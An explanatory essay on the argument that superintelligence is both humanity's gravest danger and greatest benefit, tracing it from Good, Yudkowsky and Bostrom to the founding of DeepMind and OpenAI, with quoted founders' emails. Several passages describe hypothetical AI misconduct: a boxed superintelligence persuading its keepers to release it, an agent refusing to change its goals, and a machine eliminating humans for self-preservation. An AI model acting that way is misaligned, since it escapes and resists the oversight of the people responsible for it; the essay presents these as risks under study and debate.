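# The argument that superintelligence is both the gravest danger and the greatest benefit, and its use by frontier AI companies

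## What was the original argument about superintelligence?

The promise-and-peril argument is the claim that superintelligence is both the gravest threat to humanity and the route to its greatest good, so people should build it with great care rather than give it up. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the classic short version of the argument in 2003, when people discussed such machines mostly on mailing lists and in science fiction.

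The argument matters now because the founders of leading AI companies took it up. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building AI. If a chemical firm said the same about its main product, most people would expect it to shut the plant. The labs' founders had a reason for carrying on, and much of it comes from a few texts written before any of the companies existed.

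Three more terms come up often. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, though companies define the threshold differently. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, even if people survive. Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of him (Khatchadourian, 2015). Alignment, usually called "friendliness" in 2003, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend.

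### Good's last invention and Yudkowsky's reversal

I. J. Good was a mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park and worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, the better one could improve on that, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

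When the political philosopher John Gray retold the story in *The human era is ending* (2023), his quotation stopped just before the proviso. But Good had worried about control from early on. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces the concern to a paper Good wrote in 1959, and before that to a 1951 remark by Turing that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In the 1959 paper, Good thought the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and he wanted the machines to aim to serve human beings.

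Good later changed his mind about the opening sentence. Gray quotes an autobiographical note from 1998, written in the third person, in which Good says that "survival" should probably read "extinction". He believed international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines, and wrote, "He thinks we are lemmings." Good saw competition as a reason for despair, but a few years later Bostrom used a very similar thought, that the technology will come whatever anyone prefers, as a reason to build it.

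Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, changed his views in roughly the same direction as Good, but faster. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed how to bring about the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human minds appear, and set out the technologies, effort and money this would take. He also helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. In a mailing-list message of December 2004, he said he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Believing that smarter minds are bound to be kinder would plausibly favour speed, since the only remaining worry would be delay.

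In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky separated two problems that had been mistakenly treated as one: how to create a mind at or above the human level, and whether that mind would benefit the world. He set out to describe design features that would make it benevolent. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

Yudkowsky's mature statement is a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in a volume that Bostrom co-edited. He had finished a draft two years earlier (Yudkowsky, 2006). He argued that few people would knowingly press a button that destroys the world, so the person to fear is the one who is confident that the button does something else. Researchers might build a powerful AI by combining algorithms that happen to work, without deeply understanding how the whole system operates, and still feel sure it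 will be friendly. He thought people could survive their ignorance as long as they recognized it, and that false confidence was the deadly mistake. The description fits today's models uncomfortably well, since they are trained on huge amounts of data and their makers understand only parts of what results.

The chapter also explains why someone so worried about AI might still want to build it. Yudkowsky sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate. A local plan needs one determined group with enough money, a majoritarian plan needs most people to go along, and a unanimous plan fails if anyone defects. Speeding up a good technology takes only a local plan. Slowing a dangerous one takes a majoritarian plan, which is hard, and giving it up altogether tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. If the first AI to cross some threshold of self-improvement settles the outcome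 for everyone, one careful group could in principle secure a good outcome by making that AI friendly before anyone else built one to a lower standard.

Much of the argument depends on that "suppose". Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely but did not claim to have a precise theory to support this. If no jump comes, many groups will have powerful AI at about the same time, and what one careful group does in private will matter much less. He recognized this and said the fallback would be to get most AIs built to be friendly.

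He also considered waiting for biotechnology or brain scanning to produce smarter humans who could handle the problem, instead of building AI. He didn't expect this to work in time, and he was unwilling to rely on a plan that would fail catastrophically if AI arrived first.

### Bostrom's case, step by step

Bostrom's argument is compact enough to follow line by line, unlike Yudkowsky's diffuse argument about small groups. In the last section of his short 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom asks whether humanity should delay or accelerate the development of superintelligence.

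Bostrom writes that it is hard to think of a problem a superintelligence could not at least help solve. He thinks it could use advanced nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. It could also expand people's intellectual and emotional capacities and give them an indefinite lifespan, by reversing ageing or letting them copy their minds into computers. These are claims about what is possible in principle, and the only mechanism he offers is the general one that a mind much better at research than people are would find cures they cannot.

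He then describes ways it could go wrong. Its creators might build it to serve a select group instead of humanity. Or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals. His example, which became the field's stock one, is a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also describes a less obvious failure, a "false utopia" that people would welcome at first but that turns out to have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

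Earlier in the paper, Bostrom gives two reasons why people might be unable to correct the mistake. One is that the first superintelligence might have no rival, and so could defeat any attempt to interfere with it. Even if it ran on an isolated computer and could communicate only through a text screen, it might persuade its keepers to let it out. The other is that it would not want to change its goals, just as a true friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. An agent judges its options by its current goals, and replacing a goal makes that goal less likely to be achieved, so the agent keeps it.

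By that reasoning, a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly and a paperclip-maker would go on making paperclips, which is why so much depends on the first attempt. But Bostrom limited the argument to a system with a definite, explicitly stated top goal, and recommended building superintelligence that way partly so that the argument would hold. The large models of the 2020s have no such goal written into them, so it is an open question how far they can be expected to stay friendly for the same reason.

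The third step is that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will one day have to take "the gamble" whether or not it wants to. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom had already written in his first paper on the subject, in the 1990s, that if nobody could guarantee the safety of superior artificial intellects, "they will probably be created nevertheless". This step rests on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease.

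This support is weaker than it looks, because the conjecture is conditional and its time scale is enormous. Bostrom's own illustration is that if history were run again, the industrial revolution might come at another time or place, but after a hundred thousand years or so the same inventions would probably all exist. One can accept that and still think governments could hold back a particular technology for twenty years. A company deciding whether to start a project would need to know when the technology would arrive, and the conjecture gives very little indication of that.

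The last step concerns the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. A superintelligence could reduce or remove other existential risks, such as a war or terrorist attack with advanced nanotechnology, which is Bostrom's example. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces the risk from it and, with luck, no other. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive that and then face superintelligence anyway. If each carried a 10 per cent chance of ruin, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the total risk would be 19 per cent with nanotechnology first, but 10 per cent with superintelligence first if it then removed the nanotechnology risk. Bostrom concludes that overall risk seems lowest if people implement superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

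Yudkowsky reached the same ordering in his chapter, arguing that success with AI would help with nanotechnology but that success with nanotechnology would do little to help with AI.

In Bostrom's passage, "If we get to superintelligence first" means before humanity gets to nanotechnology, though later users of the argument have not always kept to this meaning. Bostrom was comparing technologies, and his "we" is the whole species, so the passage does not describe a race between rival groups. Gray objects to this "we" because he thinks humanity does not exist as a collective agent, only as many people with conflicting values and purposes. He may be overstating this, since states have made treaties about weapons. Still, it takes some further argument to turn a recommendation addressed to humanity into advice for one firm among several.

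### Safety before speed

In 2003 Bostrom made another argument, about what he called astronomical waste, that bears directly on the phrase "as soon as possible". Stars are now burning energy that a later civilization could have used to support worthwhile lives. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. On one estimate, each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, while a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. Together the stars could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives at once, so each century of delay in settling the region loses about that many potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion potential lives a second.

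Bostrom argues that this is a reason to put safety ahead of speed, though he acknowledges that it first looks like a reason to move as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Extinction would forfeit the entire future, but a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For anyone who wants to maximize the total number of worthwhile lives, safety therefore takes priority almost regardless of the exact numbers.

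He allowed one serious exception. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist, or will exist anyway, matters, so lives that never begin are no loss to anyone. But people alive now are dying of old age. If advanced technology might let some of them live for a very long time, speed regains much of its importance, and someone with this view has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the certainty of ordinary death.

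Taken together, the two 2003 arguments weaken the case for building superintelligence "as soon as possible." Bostrom's reason for hurrying in the ethics paper was that an early superintelligence would shorten humanity's exposure to other dangers. For someone who counts future lives, there is almost no other reason to hurry. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if that year's safety work reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than the delay adds to the risk from everything else.

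So "great care" and "as soon as possible" are compatible only while hurrying does little to reduce care. In the illustration above, developing superintelligence first reduced the total risk because its own danger was the same in either order. If rushing doubled that danger to 20 per cent, developing it first would be slightly worse than developing it second, when the total risk is 19 per cent. Bostrom does not say in that sentence which should take priority when a builder cannot have both.

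People who meant to build superintelligence were soon arguing about this. In a September 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he had come to admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. Among the first to comment was Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later. Legg thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose and its work would probably have no effect on the future. He advised maximizing the safety of the first powerful AGI, since that was likely to be the one that mattered. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

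Yudkowsky answered that he had already found basic problems that looked like "automatic killers", and that AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He heard them saying, "If you delay, someone else will take the prize!" He wrote that researchers would not see what solving the problem required until they could put rivals and time pressure out of mind. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, took a middle position that still holds up. He said that cutting back on precautions because a rival is more reckless is not wrong in principle, but goes wrong when people apply the reasoning in a biased way. Nearly everyone is tempted to believe that the rival is the reckless one.

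### The argument in five premises

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs as follows. The fifth line is really the conclusion.

1. **Vast benefit.** A superintelligence with good goals could end most of the great human afflictions and reduce other existential risks.
2. **Possible catastrophe.** A superintelligence with bad or badly specified goals could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.
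3. **It will come anyway.** If superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later.
4. **Care lowers the risk.** What the builders do beforehand, above all in setting the system's goals, changes the odds of a good outcome.
5. **Therefore build carefully.** People who take the danger seriously should build superintelligence with great care rather than give it up.

Premises 1 and 2 both assume that a much more capable mind would have great power over the world, so a reader who doubts this has reason to expect less benefit as well as less danger. Premise 4 separates this position from fatalism, but in 2003 it rested largely on faith, because nobody had a method for giving a machine good goals. Late in life, Good accepted something like premise 3 but evidently had no confidence in premise 4, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

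Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is about what humanity should do. To conclude that it should build superintelligence itself, a particular group must also believe that it will be more careful than whoever would otherwise get there, that its entry will not make everyone else hurry, and that building achieves more than studying safety without building or campaigning for delay. Bostrom's paper makes none of these claims, and a company could be wrong about any of them even if the five-line argument above is sound.

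### What *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom returned to the subject at length in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). The book grew out of a chapter in a planned volume on existential risks, according to Khatchadourian, and became a best-seller. Bostrom compared humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". He opened the book with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl chick to raise as their protector and put off working out how to tame it.

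Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher said he worried about the danger roughly as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars. At the time, AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. That was a fair reason to doubt that the danger was near, but a much weaker reason to doubt premises 1 and 2, which are not about timing.

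Bostrom was more cautious about speed in the strategic chapters than in the 2003 paper. He distinguished state risks, which accumulate the longer humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which come with a transition and do not grow merely because the transition is delayed. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, so it makes sense to hurry out of the condition that allows it. The arrival of superintelligence is a step risk, and extra time to prepare can make it safer. He still wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but he argued that a later arrival would leave more time to work on what he called the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence from harming the people who made it.

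He also discussed rival projects, which the 2003 paper had not. A race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it. Each then has a reason to spend less on safety and move faster, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. He and two colleagues had already modelled this formally. With stakes this high, he added, the contest might turn violent. He recommended that projects collaborate, the earlier the better, because they would then have less cause to rush and more reason to share what they learn about control. The race dynamic fits awkwardly with the five premises, because a careful builder who joins a race gives the others one more competitor to fear.

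The book also added a principle about who should benefit. In 2003 Bostrom had already argued that every human should receive a significant share, since if the gains were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life, and the exact division would hardly matter. In 2014 he developed this into the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that firms could adopt it voluntarily through a windfall clause, a promise to distribute to everyone any profit above some enormous ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. He reasoned that signing early would cost a firm almost nothing because hardly any firm would expect to reach the ceiling.

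## How did the argument reach the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI?

Some of the people who later ran the labs were reading these writers, and arguing with them, well before *Superintelligence* became a best-seller. It is harder to establish how much the writers influenced them. The best evidence is a founder writing, near the time, that a text or a person shaped his thinking. Personal contact and shared investors are weaker evidence, since founders meet many people and take money from investors they disagree with. Similarity between their views is the weakest evidence, because people can reach the same conclusion separately, as nearly everyone who works on a technology does in thinking that it is coming anyway.

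### Legg and DeepMind

Of the founders, Shane Legg said most clearly that the argument had influenced him. He founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had become a neuroscientist. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), which he wrote in Switzerland, is mostly mathematics. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter had defined in the late 1990s. Hutter proved that AIXI would eventually act optimally wherever any general-purpose agent could, but it needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. AIXI gave Legg a way to prove theorems about superintelligence at a time when, he complained, most AI researchers left the subject to science fiction.

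In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg asked whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. He quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, and his quotation, like Gray's, stops just before the proviso that the machine must be docile. He thought machine intelligence could bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He argued that people had to start thinking about it long before it looked likely, because ethical debate usually lags behind technology. He described Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute as perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI, and listed Bostrom among the notable people who had written about the dangers. He also won a $10,000 prize that carried the institute's name. The thesis ends with the hope that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring an age of great prosperity. At that point Legg was advising people to prepare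 for machine intelligence and had not argued that anyone should build it.

Legg made that argument the same year, in comments under Yudkowsky's blog posts. He advised making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, partly because he saw Yudkowsky's group as one small competitor among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He also thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. That last point mattered more for what came later, because it makes building AI a way of doing safety research.

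In a 2009 blog post, Legg sketched an organisation something like a venture-capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop the ones that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would move to making its design as safe as possible. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, was a single team, but he had already settled on doing most of the safety work late. The plan depends on noticing serious progress early enough, and on rivals leaving time for the safety work.

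Legg gave an interview about AI risk in 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. Asked for the chance that human extinction would follow within about a year of human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He also worried about raising the alarm, because by the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

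In the same interview he returned to concrete designs and called the problem "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" because, he said, people cannot make something safe when they don't know what it is or how it will work. One reader objected that trying to understand AGI is different from trying to build it, and that researchers could study the range of possible designs, find which parts are safe, and explore only those. This is fair in principle, but it assumes that people can learn enough about such systems on paper, and in 2011 nobody knew whether they could.

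There is less evidence about Hassabis. He has long described DeepMind's plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. This closely resembles Bostrom's remark that it is hard to think of a problem a superintelligence could not help solve, but the similarity alone doesn't show that Hassabis got the idea from Bostrom, and his formula leaves out the danger. Hassabis knew the argument, since he worked beside Legg and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But he had come to AI through chess, video games and the study of memory, and he would not have needed Bostrom to want to build it.

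DeepMind's early money came from people close to the Singularity Institute. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2010, and used the occasion to meet Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who was then one of the institute's main donors. Thiel's venture firm became DeepMind's first large backer. Legg would already have known of Thiel, because Legg's thesis lists him among the speakers at the institute's 2007 conference. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, was another early investor. In a conversation that the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said that Yudkowsky's institute was the first group to bring the problem of friendly AI to his attention. This is good evidence that the institute influenced someone who invested in DeepMind, but it doesn't show that the institute influenced the founders.

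Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, went much further in February 2023, writing on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, and he had no part in DeepMind's early fundraising, but he had first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI started.

### What Altman took from Bostrom

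In early 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. In late February he published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), and a sequel in March. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

Much of the reasoning is Bostrom's too. A machine could kill people without hating them, because most goals could make use of resources that humans are using, and a machine trying to preserve itself might find things simpler with no humans around. Altman compared this to washing one's hands, which people do without any ill will towards the bacteria. He illustrated the danger of badly chosen goals with machine-learning programs, most of which try to maximize some score. As a student in Stanford's AI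 lab, he had learned that they often do so in ways nobody predicted. He also wrote that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", and that it might not be possible for humanity to survive.

In the sequel, he proposed regulation. Governments should watch for groups training very capable systems and have companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past some checkpoint, they could require developers to work on computers with no outside connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let third parties review parts of the code. Governments should also fund groups that complied, especially for safety research.

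Altman also proposed that the first superhuman system have rules that forbid it to harm humanity, let it detect other such systems under development without acting against them, and otherwise keep it from affecting the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement this. These restrictions would also prevent the system from curing diseases, at least at first. He did mention an "obvious upside case", in which people might upload their minds and live forever in computers, but he did not think it was the default.

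So the posts contain the first four premises, but they emphasize the benefits much less than Bostrom does and reach a different conclusion. Altman did not write that people who feared the technology should build it. He even dismissed the worry that regulation would give another country the lead, arguing that American companies had a huge head start.

A founder's praise for a book and restatement of its reasoning are very strong evidence of its influence. There was also personal contact. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of Yudkowsky's institute. Muehlhauser had also written a paper with Bostrom on the dangers of AI, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

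### "Someone other than Google"

Altman wrote to Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, on the evening of 25 May 2015, twelve weeks after the second post. He said he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top fifty or so researchers, offer them start-up-style pay, and hold the technology through some kind of non-profit so that it belonged to the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

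The exchange is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding mission, and the emails became exhibits. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court documents. The record is selective because each side published the messages that suited it. But the founders wrote these emails long before the lawsuit, so the emails are better evidence of their reasoning than their later testimony to the jury.

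In the May email, Altman goes from "it will come anyway" to "so we should do it" in about two lines. Bostrom's version of the premise was a conjecture about what humanity will invent over a very long time. Altman's conclusion depended on a claim about the next few years, and he gave no argument for it. Whether or not anyone could have stopped AI, he had explained in his second post how governments might at least control it.

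The meaning of "first" had also changed, since Bostrom wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology and Altman wanted his own project before Google's. Altman's project would make people safer only if the new lab was more careful than Google or better owned. Altman's case was about ownership. He promised to comply with regulation and "aggressively support" it, but he wrote nothing in the email about machines with the wrong goals.

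Altman's next proposal, on 24 June, did mention safety. In the email, now in the Tech Emails archive under *Musk v. Altman*, he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the lab should aim to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Although the plan was meant to keep AI out of a few hands, Altman proposed himself and four billionaires: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

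In March, Altman had offered regulation as the main response to the danger. In the same June email, he brought up a public letter on regulation. He thought it best to release the letter after the lab, a new competitor, was under way, with a message about the constraints the world needed.

*Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that Altman said at a conference run by Airbnb that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". People have quoted the joke against him ever since, though he seems to have meant both the warning and the prediction about companies. He also said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to research on AI safety.

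### Musk and Page

Musk gives a different account of OpenAI's origin. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported his testimony in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, the first day of testimony in the trial. Musk told the jury that Larry Page, the Google co-founder, had predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning a person who sides with humans against future digital beings. Musk said this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes", and noted that he now had his own for-profit AI company.

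The quarrel probably happened, since other accounts describe it, but they disagree about when. Musk put it in 2015, and his biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013. *The New York Times* placed it at Musk's birthday party in the summer of 2015. If the newspaper is right, Page's insult came after Altman had proposed the lab and Musk had agreed to the plan, so it could only have strengthened a decision Musk had already made. Even if the quarrel happened earlier, Musk got the idea of starting a lab from Altman, as far as the emails show.

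The story does explain why Google frightened Musk. If Page really did not mind machines replacing people, then he and a misaligned AI might bring about the same result, and a fear about who owned AI would also be a fear about extinction. In his emails, however, Musk wrote mostly about a narrower worry, that DeepMind would win. He had been an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Yudkowsky had observed in 2008 that AI researchers feel the prospect of losing a race much more vividly than the prospect of killing everyone, and the description fits Musk, though he was not a researcher.

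In April 2016 Musk still expressed both fears together. After a journalist asked about Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Musk's warnings were "hysterical", Musk wrote to an aide that powerful technologies are double-edged, and that it was wise to approach AI with caution and make sure no single company or person controlled it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he added.

### Should AI be open?

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected the lab's work to surpass human intelligence, but that it would be open source and everyone could use it, not just Google. When Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional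 bad actor. He thought a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it, was the worse danger.

Within a week the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published a reply, *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog, Slate Star Codex. It opens with a parable in which some rich and clever people in the 1920s worry that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a bomb that anyone could make from the parts of a Model T Ford, though a small mistake in building it would blow up half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, they mail the instructions to every household.

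Alexander then described a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The only hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and give her team a lead. If she publishes everything she learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is developed.

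He granted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can control it easily, since the remaining problem is then who owns it. He doubted both conditions and suspected a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from unimpressive machines to superhuman ones. Evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons, so the gap between unimpressive and superhuman intelligence may be small. This is a loose analogy, and AI has since improved over years rather than weeks. His doubt about control doesn't depend on the analogy. A slow takeoff lets people see failures while they are still small, but it doesn't stop a careless group from taking a published design and leaving out the precautions.

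Alexander was less convincing on how bad the wrong owner would be. He wrote that he would prefer constitutional government to Google ruling the world with an obedient superintelligence, but that Google's rule would not be nearly as bad as the destruction of the human race. That holds if the ruler is tolerable or can eventually be replaced. But a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might cost humanity most of its future, which would make it an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. The OpenAI founders could have made this argument in reply.

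In private, OpenAI's founders mostly agreed with Alexander. On 2 January 2016 someone sent Musk his post, warning that publishing AI research might increase the danger, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that Alexander was worried about a hard takeoff, and that the lab should become less open as AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

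This was three weeks after the launch. In March, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, prepared a similar answer for *Wired*'s fact-checker, that the lab would give its research away for now but might later hold back something dangerous. It would therefore be unfair to call this a secret plan, but the change undid much of Altman's reply to Levy. If OpenAI kept the most powerful systems to itself, there would not be many equally capable AIs to restrain a bad actor, and the public would have to rely on whoever controlled OpenAI to share the benefits.

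### An "AGI dictatorship"

In 2017, OpenAI's founders quarreled openly over who would control it. Sutskever had concluded that AGI would need very fast computers and therefore a great deal of capital, and the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company to raise it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and "initial control of the company", though he wrote that this would change quickly.

On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to bring about a good future and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand why being chief executive mattered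 so much to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding the lab unless they committed to stay.

Sutskever and Brockman applied the argument to their own side, which nobody does in the earlier emails. If the danger is one person controlling AGI, good intentions in 2015 do not remove it, and a lab founded to keep that power from Hassabis has to explain why nobody inside the lab will end up with it. Musk left the board in 2018, and that December he emailed the others that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis". OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes a pledge to avoid uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power.

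Over the nine years from Legg's thesis to this letter, the founders kept using parts of the same argument while the feared outcome changed.

| Text | Premises in use | Feared outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine super intelligence*, 2008 | Vast benefit, possible catastrophe, care lowers the risk | A powerful machine that nobody has prepared for |
| Legg's comments, 2008 | Possible catastrophe, comes anyway, care lowers the risk, so build | A team that ignores safety finishes first |
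| Altman's posts, early 2015 | All four, with the benefit faint; regulate, rather than build | A machine indifferent to people |
| Altman to Musk, 25 May 2015 | Comes anyway, so build | Google finishes first |
| Altman to Musk, 24 June 2015 | Vast benefit, care lowers the risk, so build | A few people hold all the power |
| Sutskever and Brockman, September 2017 | Possible catastrophe, care in designing the company | One person controls AGI |

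Bostrom had also worried about who would own a superintelligence, and his common good principle was meant to guard against one that served only a few people. But he treated misuse and misalignment as separate dangers. A dictator needs a superintelligence that obeys him, so if nobody knows how to make one obey, it matters much less who owns it.

Sutskever and Brockman still mentioned misaligned AI in 2017, but only in passing, when they compared their own neglect of the control question to AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. The fear that the wrong person or company will own AGI is far more useful to someone starting a company, because it is a reason to found a rival. Fear of the AI itself is at least as good a reason to stay out of the field as to enter it.

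### Did transhumanism produce the labs?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. Their acronym covers seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also a leading British eugenicist. Later transhumanists hoped to improve humanity through technology, and some of them, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, came to see superintelligence as both the route to utopia and the main threat to it. Their readers and donors then helped to found and fund the labs. In Gebru and Torres's view, talk of "safe AGI" that benefits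 all humanity lets companies concentrate power while avoiding accountability for the harm they do now.

Transhumanism has several links to DeepMind and OpenAI. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk on superintelligence that Legg gave on Halloween 2009 to about fifty people at a meeting of UKH+, a British transhumanist society. He ended on a slide about a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Altman's posts mention uploading minds, merging humans with machines, and making a machine that would be "a descendent of humanity". Thiel and Tallinn both came to DeepMind through the Singularity Institute.

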